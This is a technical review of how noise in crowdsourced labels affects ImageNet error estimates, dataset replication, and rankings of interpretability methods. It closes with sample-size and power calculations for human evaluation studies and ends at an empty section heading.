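The expert review showed that the crowd's overall error count was about right, although some of its corrections were wrong. Workers found errors in 42% of the flagged images and experts found errors in 41% of the same images, but the two groups often disagreed about the right answer. Workers accepted the model's suggestion as the correction for 25% of the images, compared with 18% for experts. Experts more often said that neither label fitted, and they spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for workers.

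In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) allowed several correct labels for each image in ImageNet's validation set. They collected candidate labels from six models and asked five crowdworkers per task which candidates were present. They combined the answers with the Dawid-Skene method, which matched labels from five experts somewhat better than a majority vote did. The resulting dataset, ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the original ImageNet labels are right for 90% of those images. The other 3,163 images were left without a label. The workers never saw about half the validation set, because Beyer and colleagues kept the original label whenever all the models agreed with it. This would have missed any error that the models shared with the original label.

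The most recent full review is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). Seven trained annotators, helped by model suggestions, drew a box around every noticeable object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images should have more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the classes. The annotators kept running into cases that the instructions didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and the researchers had to revise the class definitions as they went.

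| Review of ImageNet's validation labels | Judges | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | Five MTurk workers per image | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, extrapolated from a sample | Experts | About 20% |
| Beyer and colleagues, counting images left without a label | Five crowdworkers per task | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Seven trained annotators | About 12% |

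The last three estimates differ partly because the reviewers followed different rules. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the last two reviews image by image and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Some of that disagreement must come from mistakes in the reviews, so neither is perfect ground truth.

Errors are also much more common in some subsets of images than in others. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. According to Volkov and colleagues' labels, 61% of these images were mislabelled, compared with 11% overall, so a researcher who selects "hard" images this way will mostly get mislabelled ones.

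### Do corrected labels change which model looks best?

For most comparisons on ImageNet, correcting the labels changes the scores more than the models' ranking. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models before and after correction and found essentially the same ranking on the whole test set. The ranking changed drastically only on the images with corrected labels, where NASNet fell from first place to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

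Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. But part of the reversal may come from how the team chose the images. They used a ResNet-50 to flag errors in ImageNet and included an image only if workers preferred that model's suggestion to the original label. This gave an advantage to models that resemble ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 itself came second.

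Beyer and colleagues found separate evidence that models learn labelling habits. Most pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes. A model that recognised everything and picked one correct label at random would match the original label on about 30% of the pictures labelled "desktop computer". Two strong models matched it on 71%, so they had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet was likely to use. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on their new labels among the weaker half of the models in the study, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

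A near-perfect score can even mean that a model is reproducing labelling errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document dataset, estimates that 10.5% of its labels are wrong. A model that scores 98.8% on such labels must reproduce most of the errors.

The order is less stable when the models being compared learned in different ways. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images of 625 classes and tested 13 models. The top two and the bottom five kept their places, but five of the six in between moved. EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's own labels, fell from third to fifth, while a version of SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, rose from sixth to fourth. General-purpose models that process both images and text gained the most, by 6 to 11 points, compared with at most 1.4 points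 for models that relied on ImageNet's training labels.

Rechecking only a model's apparent mistakes can raise its measured accuracy but not lower it, because wrong answers that were marked correct are never reviewed. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five expert reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes made by one strong model on a set of about 20,000 ImageNet images that already allowed several labels per image. They judged that 298 of them (44%) were correct, unclear or the fault of the reference label, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. They did not recheck the answers already marked correct.

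### When noise decides which images enter a dataset

Noisy ratings can also bias a dataset when researchers use them to choose what goes into it. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-v2, a replica of ImageNet, to check whether models had overfit the original test set. Accuracy on the replica was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of that drop to noise in the MTurk ratings used to select the images.

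Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally easy to recognise. They showed MTurk workers a grid of images and asked them to select the ones that belonged to a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, and models do much better on images with a high frequency. They measured this frequency for ImageNet images and new candidates from the photo site Flickr, using about ten workers per image. They then picked Flickr images so that the frequencies in each class had the same distribution as in ImageNet.

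An observed frequency from ten workers is only an estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and the coins in the second are fair. If you flip each coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, their results match the first pile's. On the next ten flips, those fair coins will land heads about half the time. The original flips can't reveal this difference because you used them to choose which coins to keep.

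ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality filter, and the Flickr candidates had not, so typical candidates had lower true frequencies. A candidate with a high observed frequency was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same one. Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, with parameters $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for ImageNet and $(\alpha, \beta)$ for Flickr. After matching with $n$ workers per image, the distribution of true frequencies in the replica is

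$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, matching with ten workers gives a mixture of 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. In the original ratings, the replica's average selection frequency was slightly higher than ImageNet's (73% against 71%). In the new ratings, it was lower (80.7% against 85.2%). Both averages probably rose because the new study paid more and screened its workers, but the workers could not tell which dataset an image came from.

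The original ratings also support the explanation, and the difference in workers can't have affected these results. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original ratings per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. The ratings they used for matching also overestimated the images' selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with ratings they had set aside.

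They then estimated how accurate models would be on the replica if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's:

| Method | Remaining accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new observed frequencies | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points |

Reweighting alone leaves some bias, because even 40 ratings are noisy. The jackknife repeats the calculation, leaving out one rating per image each time, and uses the change in the result to estimate the remaining bias. The last method treats each image's count of selections as a random draw that depends on its unknown true frequency. By this method, noise in the ratings explains roughly 8 points of the 11.7-point gap, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, though the exact share depends on the model. Engstrom and colleagues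 did not account for some workers selecting more images than others, and they expect that doing so would explain more of the gap.

The same thing can happen when interpretability researchers use crowd scores to match units. Suppose a researcher picks units from two networks that ten workers rated as equally interpretable, to compare them on something else. If the second network's units are generally less interpretable, the ones chosen from it are more likely to have been overrated by chance, and new workers will rate them lower on average than the units from the first network. Choosing the highest-scoring items when scores are noisy also favours items that were overrated by chance. In both cases, the remedy is to have the chosen items rated again and discard the ratings used to choose them.

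### ImageNet as both concept label and answer key

The neuron study used ImageNet labels in two ways. To validate their method, Oikarinen and colleagues described each test neuron with the ImageNet class, or group of classes, that correlated best with its activations, and took that correlation as the true score. They also treated the labels as the correct answers when measuring the workers' error rate.

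For the first job, a 12% error rate has a fairly small effect on the scores. Each image has one label out of 1,000, so a wrong label adds a false positive to only one class. Suppose 6 of the 50 images labelled as one kind of lizard show something else, and 6 images of that lizard have other labels. If those mistakes are unrelated to the unit's activation, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.44. If instead one crowdworker with a 23% error rate judged whether each image showed that lizard, the measured correlation would be 0.02.

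Missing labels distort scores more. Volkov and colleagues show a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also contains a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. If an object appears in 500 images but only 50 of them, chosen without regard to the unit's activation, have its label, a unit that has a correlation of 0.50 with the object will have a correlation of only 0.16 with the label. Researchers can largely avoid this by testing on concepts such as animals, which are usually the main subject of a picture. Oikarinen and colleagues chose classes they considered unambiguous.

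Missing labels also make raters look worse than they are. If a worker correctly says that the "computer mouse" picture contains a keyboard, the study would count that as an error because ImageNet doesn't list one. This probably explains only a small part of the 23% error rate. If 5% of the yes-or-no reference answers were wrong, independently of the workers' own mistakes, the workers' true error rate would be (0.23 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10), or 20%. The share of wrong reference answers could be higher in a sample that over-represents images where a model detects the concept, because some of those images will show an object that ImageNet left out.

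The two jobs are harder to separate when the network was trained on ImageNet, as both networks in the neuron study were. A unit in such a network may respond more to the kind of picture labelled "desktop computer" in ImageNet than to desktop computers in general. Its activations would then correlate better with the ImageNet label than with the object. Workers who identified the object perfectly would produce a lower score than the supposedly true one, and the study would count the difference as crowd error.

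The newer annotations make a better answer key because they record several objects per image. They aren't neutral either, since Volkov's annotators saw suggestions from models and did not mark objects too small to notice at a glance. For gold items, a researcher could use only the images on which Beyer's and Volkov's groups agree about the concept. That would exclude many borderline pictures, so an error rate measured on the rest would understate the rate for the whole dataset.

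## Do rankings of interpretability methods survive a change of workers, instructions or scoring?

Correcting ImageNet's labels changes the scores of image classifiers more than their order. Researchers who use crowd judgments to compare interpretability methods also need the order to be stable, because they care less about a method's exact score than about whether it beats the alternatives. That result is only useful if it holds when somebody else collects the judgments, words the question differently or combines the answers in another way.

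### Approval rates and careless highlighting

Chiang and Lee studied tasks in which workers highlight the words that justify an answer. They hand-picked 100 items with correct and obvious labels from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and CoS-E contains common-sense questions with five possible answers. Three MTurk workers annotated each item for eight cents apiece. In the instructions, the researchers warned that they would reject any submission without a highlighted word.

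The first experiment varied the approval rate that workers needed to take part. About 17% of the submissions for CoS-E were blank when the researchers admitted anyone with a rate above 80%, compared with 1.7% when they required a rate above 95%. The looser setting also admitted workers who would have passed the stricter one, so workers with rates between 80% and 95% probably left more than 17% of their submissions blank.

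Blank submissions are easy to remove, but other bad work is harder to spot. At every approval rate, some workers highlighted only the first word, chose words at random or missed obviously important ones. Some workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification also did consistently poor work. Average speed didn't help identify bad work either. The researchers expected each item to take about 40 seconds. On the film reviews, the group with the loosest filter had the longest average, at 71 seconds, but about a third of that group took less than 30 seconds and another third took more than 90.

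Chiang and Lee did not test whether the approval rate changes which explanation method scores best. Random highlighting would only shrink the differences between methods, but workers who mark only the first word could change the ranking, because their highlights would favor a method that tends to pick words at the start of a sentence.

### Seven ways to ask for important words

For the second experiment, the researchers posted ten trial tasks, open to workers with an approval rate above 95% and more than 5,000 approved tasks. They then selected by hand those who took a reasonable time and consistently gave valid answers. Differences between the results are therefore more likely to come from the instructions than from carelessness.

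These workers highlighted the same items under seven different instructions. In four vague versions, workers had to pick either "words" or "parts" that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. In a fifth, more precise version, they had to highlight a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. The last two added four example annotations to the "parts that support" version, showing either a few key words or complete phrases.

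Chiang and Lee then compared the highlights with the output of five explanation methods, which they applied to BERT, a language model they had trained further on each dataset. Each method scores the importance of every word to the model:

- Gradient measures how strongly the model's score for the right answer responds to a tiny change in the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.
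- Smooth Gradient averages that measurement over several copies of the embedding with random noise added.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an all-zero embedding to the real one.
- Occlusion hides the word and measures how much the score changes.
- LIME removes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

If the workers highlighted four words in a sentence on average, the method's four highest-scoring words counted as its answer. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa between that answer and each of the three workers' highlights, kept the highest of the three values and averaged these over the 100 items. For the film reviews, this gave:

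| Instruction | Share of words highlighted | Gradient | Smooth Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Parts that support it | 32% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Words that support it | 36% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
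| Parts that support it, with examples of key words | 36% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Parts that support it, with examples of phrases | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first, at 0.47, when workers choose highlights by imagining each word removed. When workers have seen examples of complete phrases, it scores 0.34 and drops to third, behind Gradient and Smooth Gradient at 0.41. A researcher who collected only one set of highlights could have reported either order, depending on which set it was.

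Integrated Gradients' score falls almost steadily as workers highlight more words, while Gradient's hardly changes. Integrated Gradients may be good at finding the one or two most important words and worse at choosing the rest. But a longer highlight also forces every method to return more words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how workers understand the instruction from the effect of how many words they highlight. Scoring each method's complete ranking of the words, instead of a fixed number from the top, would help separate these effects.

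Part of the ranking survived the change of instructions. The three gradient-based methods beat Occlusion and LIME under all seven instructions, even the one about removing words, which closely resembles how Occlusion works. Occlusion scored 0.34 under that instruction, no better than under "parts that support".

The example annotations had less effect than the precise wording. Chiang and Lee expected workers who imagined removing words to produce highlights like those in the key-word examples. Workers who saw these examples still highlighted 36% of the words, while those who followed the precise instruction highlighted 21%. The precise instruction also led to the highest agreement between workers on the film reviews, and examples did not raise agreement.

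Most of these patterns did not hold on CoS-E. The precise instruction again produced the shortest highlights, at 20% of the words. But Gradient and Smooth Gradient scored highest under every instruction, between 0.55 and 0.61, and Integrated Gradients never scored above 0.36. Under the instruction that had put it first on the film reviews, Integrated Gradients scored 0.30 and came third, so changing the dataset lowered its rank as much as changing the instruction had.

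BERT's accuracy also differed between the two datasets: it classified 91.2% of the film reviews correctly but answered only 48.5% of the CoS-E questions correctly. Chiang and Lee suggest that the explanation methods may not work well on a model that performs so poorly. They report no margins of error, so the differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between Gradient and Smooth Gradient may be due to chance. Keeping the highest of three kappas also lets a method score well by matching any one worker, which makes the score more generous where workers disagree.

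Users of published highlights often can't check for such effects. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark and found that four lacked the workers' qualifications and the other three lacked detailed instructions.

### A pilot with known answers

Oikarinen's group ran its comparison of neuron explanation methods twice, which provides a second test. The final version, *Beyond Top Activations*, began with the pilot in which workers, checked against ImageNet's labels, were wrong 23% of the time. Nine MTurk workers judged each of 600 images for ten neurons from ResNet-50. These 54,000 ratings would have cost about $216 at the study's rate of 0.4 cents each.

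Agreement between raters (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.395 for the workers in the pilot, and 0.774 when three of the researchers rated images for the same neurons. If every rating had an independent 23% chance of being wrong, the workers' kappa could not have exceeded 0.29. Because it was higher, the workers must have tended to misjudge the same images, or made one kind of error, such as missing the concept, much more often than the other.

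In the main study, kappa fell to 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16, a transformer classifier. The pilot, which used deliberately clear concepts, therefore probably overestimated how well crowdworkers would do on explanations from real methods.

### How importance sampling chooses the images

A correlation score covers all 50,000 images, but workers can only label a few. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 180 would contain about two examples of it, too few for a stable score. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for the resulting bias.

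An image contributes to the correlation through the product of two standardised values: the neuron's activation and the concept label, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The sampling probabilities that minimise the variance of the estimate are proportional to the size of that product:

$$q^*(i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

If a concept appears in 1% of images, its standardised label is 9.95 for images with the concept and −0.10 for images without it. An image with the concept should therefore be 99 times as likely to be sampled as one without it, if their activations are equally unusual. About half the sampled images would then contain the concept, compared with 1% of the dataset.

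The true labels are unknown before the study, so the researchers substituted estimates from SigLIP, the image model that also supplies a prior for their aggregation method. They then mixed the resulting probabilities with uniform ones:

$$q(i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(i) + 0.2\,p(i)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the probability of picking image $i$ uniformly at random, 1 in 50,000. The estimate weights each sampled image by $p(i)/q(i)$, so an image that is ten times as likely to be picked as another counts for a tenth as much. The uniform part makes it possible to select images that SigLIP overlooks. It also keeps every image's weight below 5. Without it, a single overlooked image could dominate the score.

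The technique works best where SigLIP is accurate. In simulations with 180 images, it cut the average relative error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error was 27% with or without the technique. An explanation in unusual or vague language may therefore get a less precise score than a plain one such as "lizard". This imprecision adds noise to the comparison between methods even if it doesn't favour one of them.

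Importance sampling and the aggregation method together cut the estimated cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The pilot suggested that the correlation for a single neuron and explanation would still be off by about 20% with SigLIP's prior and 25% without it.

### Five methods on two networks

The main study tested 100 random neurons from a late layer of each network. Each neuron had one explanation from each of five methods, and three workers judged 180 images for every explanation. The researchers had chosen these five by scoring a larger set of methods with SigLIP alone, so workers never judged the methods that SigLIP scored lowest.

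The study restricted Linear Explanations and INVERT to one concept per neuron. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, and INVERT can combine concepts with logical operators. CLIP-Dissect picks a description from a fixed vocabulary. DnD and MAIA use language models to write descriptions, and MAIA does so as an agent that writes and runs code.

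The researchers combined the workers' answers in three ways: by majority vote, with BRAgg and the same prior for every image, and with BRAgg and SigLIP's prior. The average correlation scores were:

| Method | ResNet-50, majority vote | ResNet-50, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, majority vote | ViT, flat prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
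| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in all six columns, but the order below it is less stable. On the transformer, switching from majority vote to SigLIP's prior moves MAIA from last to third and DnD from third to last. On ResNet-50, three methods are practically tied at 0.098 by majority vote, but they differ by up to 0.03 with SigLIP's prior.

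The aggregation method also affects how strong the evidence is for the top-ranked method. With SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations beats every other method by a statistically significant margin on both networks. With the flat prior, which leaves SigLIP out of the aggregation, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is not significant (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the transformer). These p-values are the chance of seeing such a lead if the two methods were equally good.

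Those p-values don't quite match the published averages and standard errors, which imply about 0.04 for ResNet-50 and 0.32 for the transformer in a one-sided test, or 0.09 and 0.65 in a two-sided one. Whichever p-values are used, the lead on ResNet-50 is borderline and there is hardly any evidence of a lead on the transformer.

On the transformer, Linear Explanations leads CLIP-Dissect by only 0.008 with the flat prior but by 0.088 with the SigLIP prior. The larger lead may be real, because the SigLIP prior may correct the workers' mistakes. But of the two methods, Linear Explanations is the one that uses SigLIP, in a different size, so its explanations and the labels may share SigLIP's mistakes.

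The researchers repeated the analysis with a prior from SigLIP 2, a newer model, and all five methods kept their ranks on both networks, so the order doesn't depend on one particular version. This is weaker evidence against shared mistakes, because models from the same family may make the same ones. A prior from an unrelated model would be a better test. The researchers tried two such models, CLIP and DINOv3, on the pilot data, but recalculated the main results with SigLIP 2.

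Better support for Linear Explanations comes from a test without crowdworkers. For each class in three other image datasets, the researchers looked for the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name. They then measured how well that neuron's activation picked out the class, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
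|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations leads on all three, but only barely on Places365. DnD and INVERT switch ranks there, so this test doesn't settle the order of the lower ranks either.

#### What the scoring rewards

The researchers think Linear Explanations does well because it is the only method they tested that is optimised to explain the whole range of a neuron's activations. The correlation score also covers the whole range, so the winning method's objective is close to the measure used to judge it. Scoring the whole range is reasonable if a good explanation should predict weak activations too. But a researcher who only wants to know what activates a neuron most strongly might prefer another method, and a test on top-activating images could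 rank the methods differently.

The choice of workers may also affect the rankings. The researchers warn that crowdworkers could favour simple descriptions over those that need expert knowledge. For example, one transformer neuron seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. Workers who can't tell an ibex from other horned animals would label too many pictures as ibexes, and a correct description would lose points. This could partly explain why DnD and MAIA did no better than simpler methods, although the researchers instead blame descriptions that are too specific and vary in quality. Having experts label the same images could distinguish between these two causes.

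### Did the ranking hold between the two versions?

The first version of the neuron study, which Oikarinen and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025, compared the same five methods on the same two layers. It used 90 images and two raters per explanation, and cost $720. The scores below come from human ratings with BRAgg's flat prior:

| Method | ResNet-50, 2025 | ResNet-50, 2026 | ViT, 2025 | ViT, 2026 |
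|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| DnD | 0.158 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.098 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations kept first place on both networks, but most scores fell by a sixth to two fifths. CLIP-Dissect and DnD swapped second and third place on ResNet-50. On the transformer, MAIA fell from third to last and DnD rose from last to third. With SigLIP's prior, the transformer order did not change, which may be partly because SigLIP contributed to the labels both times.

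The second study isn't a clean replication. The same team ran both studies on the same platform, but in the second it used twice as many images, added an extra rater, and raised the error rate that BRAgg assumes from 13% to 23%. The neurons and their descriptions were probably the same, since both versions report identical costs for generating MAIA's descriptions. If so, the comparison can't show how the ranking would change with another random set of neurons.

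The new assumption about the error rate is unlikely to have caused the fall in scores, because a majority vote doesn't use it and gave scores about as low as BRAgg's in 2026. Noisier ratings could have caused the fall. If three raters are each wrong 23% of the time, their majority is wrong 13.4% of the time, about as often as a single rater with a 13% error rate. So if the workers really had become that much less accurate, the third rater would not have made up for it. But the two error rates come from pilots with different numbers of neurons and images, so the second pilot may have included harder cases.

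The first version also overstated its precision, which shows that a small pilot can make a crowd study look considerably more precise than it is. The pilot suggested that scores for single explanations would be off by 12% to 16%. The final version estimated 20% to 25%, even though it collected three times as many ratings per explanation. The estimated saving from the new techniques also shrank, from 150 times in the first version to about 60 on the Oikarinen and colleagues workshop poster and about 40 in the final paper.

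### When the network determines the right answer

The two-image prediction task avoids some of these problems because the network's activations determine which image is correct, so nobody has to decide what counts as a lizard or an important word. Workers can still be careless, and Zimmermann and colleagues discarded a large part of their data for this reason.

The researchers admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 2,000 approved tasks. Each person had to pass practice trials before answering 40 real questions and five obvious ones that served as attention checks. Among other rules, the researchers excluded anyone who missed more than one attention check, finished in under 135 seconds or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. Only 76,000 of the 133,310 responses passed. Some of the rest failed only because the worker had taken part before,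 but 35% of all responses failed for other reasons, so an approval rate of 99% clearly did not guarantee careful work.

The study's clearest ranking compares two ways of explaining a unit. Workers saw either natural photographs that activate the unit strongly or feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate it. The photographs helped more on all seven networks tested with both. Two earlier experiments, involving some of the same researchers, also found that feature visualisations did no better than photographs. This ranking has held up across several networks, but always with much the same task.

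Workers' confidence was also a better guide to accuracy with photographs than with feature visualisations. People who felt sure of their answer were more often right on almost all the networks when they saw photographs, but on at most two when they saw feature visualisations.

The ranking of the networks is much less clear and depends partly on which kind of explanation workers see. With photographs, most differences between the nine networks were not statistically significant. With feature visualisations, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that fool a network) did significantly better than every other network except GoogLeNet, an older classifier.

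In a pilot for the study, the first authors and other lab members took the test themselves, and their accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between GoogLeNet and the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The researchers decided that a gap this large would matter in practice. The main experiment used crowdworkers and collected many more responses, and it found no practically relevant differences between any of the networks. Because both the participants and the amount of data changed, we can't attribute the different results to the crowdworkers alone.

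Zimmermann and colleagues made the questions harder by testing less extreme images on two networks, and this changed the ranking of individual units. With feature visualisations, accuracy was already close to chance for images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. The size of a unit's drop in accuracy had little to do with its original score, so the units that people understood best in the easy version did not necessarily stay ahead.

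Some of that reshuffling is noise. With 30 responses per unit, a unit whose true score is 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so two measurements at the same difficulty would often differ by 10 points. But noise doesn't explain the overall drop, which appeared in almost every unit. A high score on the easy version mainly shows that people can recognise a unit's most extreme images, and is weak evidence that they understand that unit better than another.

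Zimmermann and colleagues' published data include the responses that failed their checks, along with each worker's confidence and reaction time. Although MTurk has closed, other researchers can use these data to test whether looser or stricter filters would have changed the ranking of the networks or the units.

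## How large must a crowd study be to tell two methods apart?

In the final version of the neuron study, 100 neurons per network were too few to separate the top two methods clearly without SigLIP. A larger study could have separated them better, but more neurons, more images, more workers and more ratings per image each reduce a different part of the uncertainty.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

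If researchers repeated a study, a method's average score would change for four reasons. They would draw different neurons, show different images and recruit different workers, and even the same worker might answer the same question differently. If these sources are independent, their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{neurons}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{images}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{workers}}}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{NMK}$$

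Here $N$ is the number of neurons, $M$ the number of images per neuron, $K$ the number of raters per image, and $W$ the total number of workers in the study. The formula works for an average of ratings when workers share the work evenly, but it is only a rough guide for a correlation score.

Adding raters per image increases $K$, which shrinks the last term. It also shrinks the workers' term, but only if the extra ratings come from new people. It doesn't reduce the error from the choice of neurons or images. Even with perfect labels, a method tested on ten neurons could look good because those ten happened to be easy to describe.

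In the neuron study, most of the uncertainty probably came from differences between neurons. The standard error of a method's average on ResNet-50 was about 0.010 with 100 neurons, so individual neurons' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.10. Based on the pilot, each score would be off by about 25% with the flat prior, or 0.03 for a score of 0.12, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.04. Measurement error would then account for only a sixth of the variance (0.0016 out of 0.0100), and eliminating it would lower the standard error from 0.010 to 0.009. The share may be larger, because the pilot used unusually clear concepts.

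### Ratings from the same worker

Differences between workers matter much more when a few people rate everything. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) put several large sets of human ratings of machine-written text on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated the sources of variation. In their "high variance" setting, which was typical of most of the datasets, the preference for one system over another had a standard deviation of 0.11 between workers and 0.14 between items. The remaining error in a single rating had a standard deviation of 0.26.

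Based on these figures, the table shows how precisely a study could measure the difference between two systems if every worker rated every item from both. Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a real one exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

| Design | Share of variance due to workers | Standard error | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
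|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 100 items | 86% | 0.068 | 0.19 |
| 3 workers, 1,000 items | 98% | 0.064 | 0.18 |
| 10 workers, 100 items | 79% | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 30 workers, 100 items | 63% | 0.025 | 0.07 |

Using ten times as many items barely helps, because the result still depends on the tastes of three people. The first row agrees with simulations by Card and colleagues, who found that three workers and 100 items are too few to detect a difference smaller than 0.2.

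Treating all 300 ratings of each system as independent would understate the standard error, giving about 0.024 instead of 0.068. If the two systems were equally good on average, a test using that smaller standard error would find a significant difference about half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated a comparison between an ideal model and a copy with 30% of its answers randomly changed. They used real ratings of toxic comments, where the same people had rated whole batches of 20. When they drew raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings were enough to tell the two models apart by accuracy. When they kept each batch's raters together, they needed 2,500. The increase may not be exactly fivefold, since they tested only a few sample sizes and none between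 1,000 and 2,500. For some other measures, the required number only doubled.

### A power calculation for neuron explanations

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a true difference of 0.02 in average correlation score, about a sixth of the best method's score on ResNet-50 with the flat prior. If each method is tested on its own random sample of neurons, the number of neurons per method is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.10^2}{0.02^2} \approx 390$$

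where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between neurons and $\delta$ is the difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level (two-sided) and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. At $2.16 per neuron and explanation, the ratings for both methods would cost about $1,700. On the transformer, the flat-prior scores had a standard error of about 0.013, which raises the requirement to about 660 neurons per method and the cost to $2,900.

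With 100 neurons per method, a study has 29% power to detect a true difference of 0.02 on ResNet-50. A low-powered study also exaggerates the differences it finds. An observed difference has to reach 0.028 to be significant in this case, so every significant result in favour of the better method would overstate the true difference by at least 40%. The average significant result would be about 0.037, nearly twice the true difference.

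A power calculation should use the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Card and colleagues advise against using the difference observed in the same study, because a difference inflated by chance would make the study look more powerful than it was.

For complicated designs, they recommend simulation:

1. Choose a number of items and workers, a true difference and the size of each source of variation.
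2. Generate artificial ratings from those assumptions.
3. Run the planned statistical test on them.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

The power is the proportion of successes. Realistic variances are hard to choose, so it makes sense to try several, ideally based on a pilot study.

### Testing both methods on the same neurons

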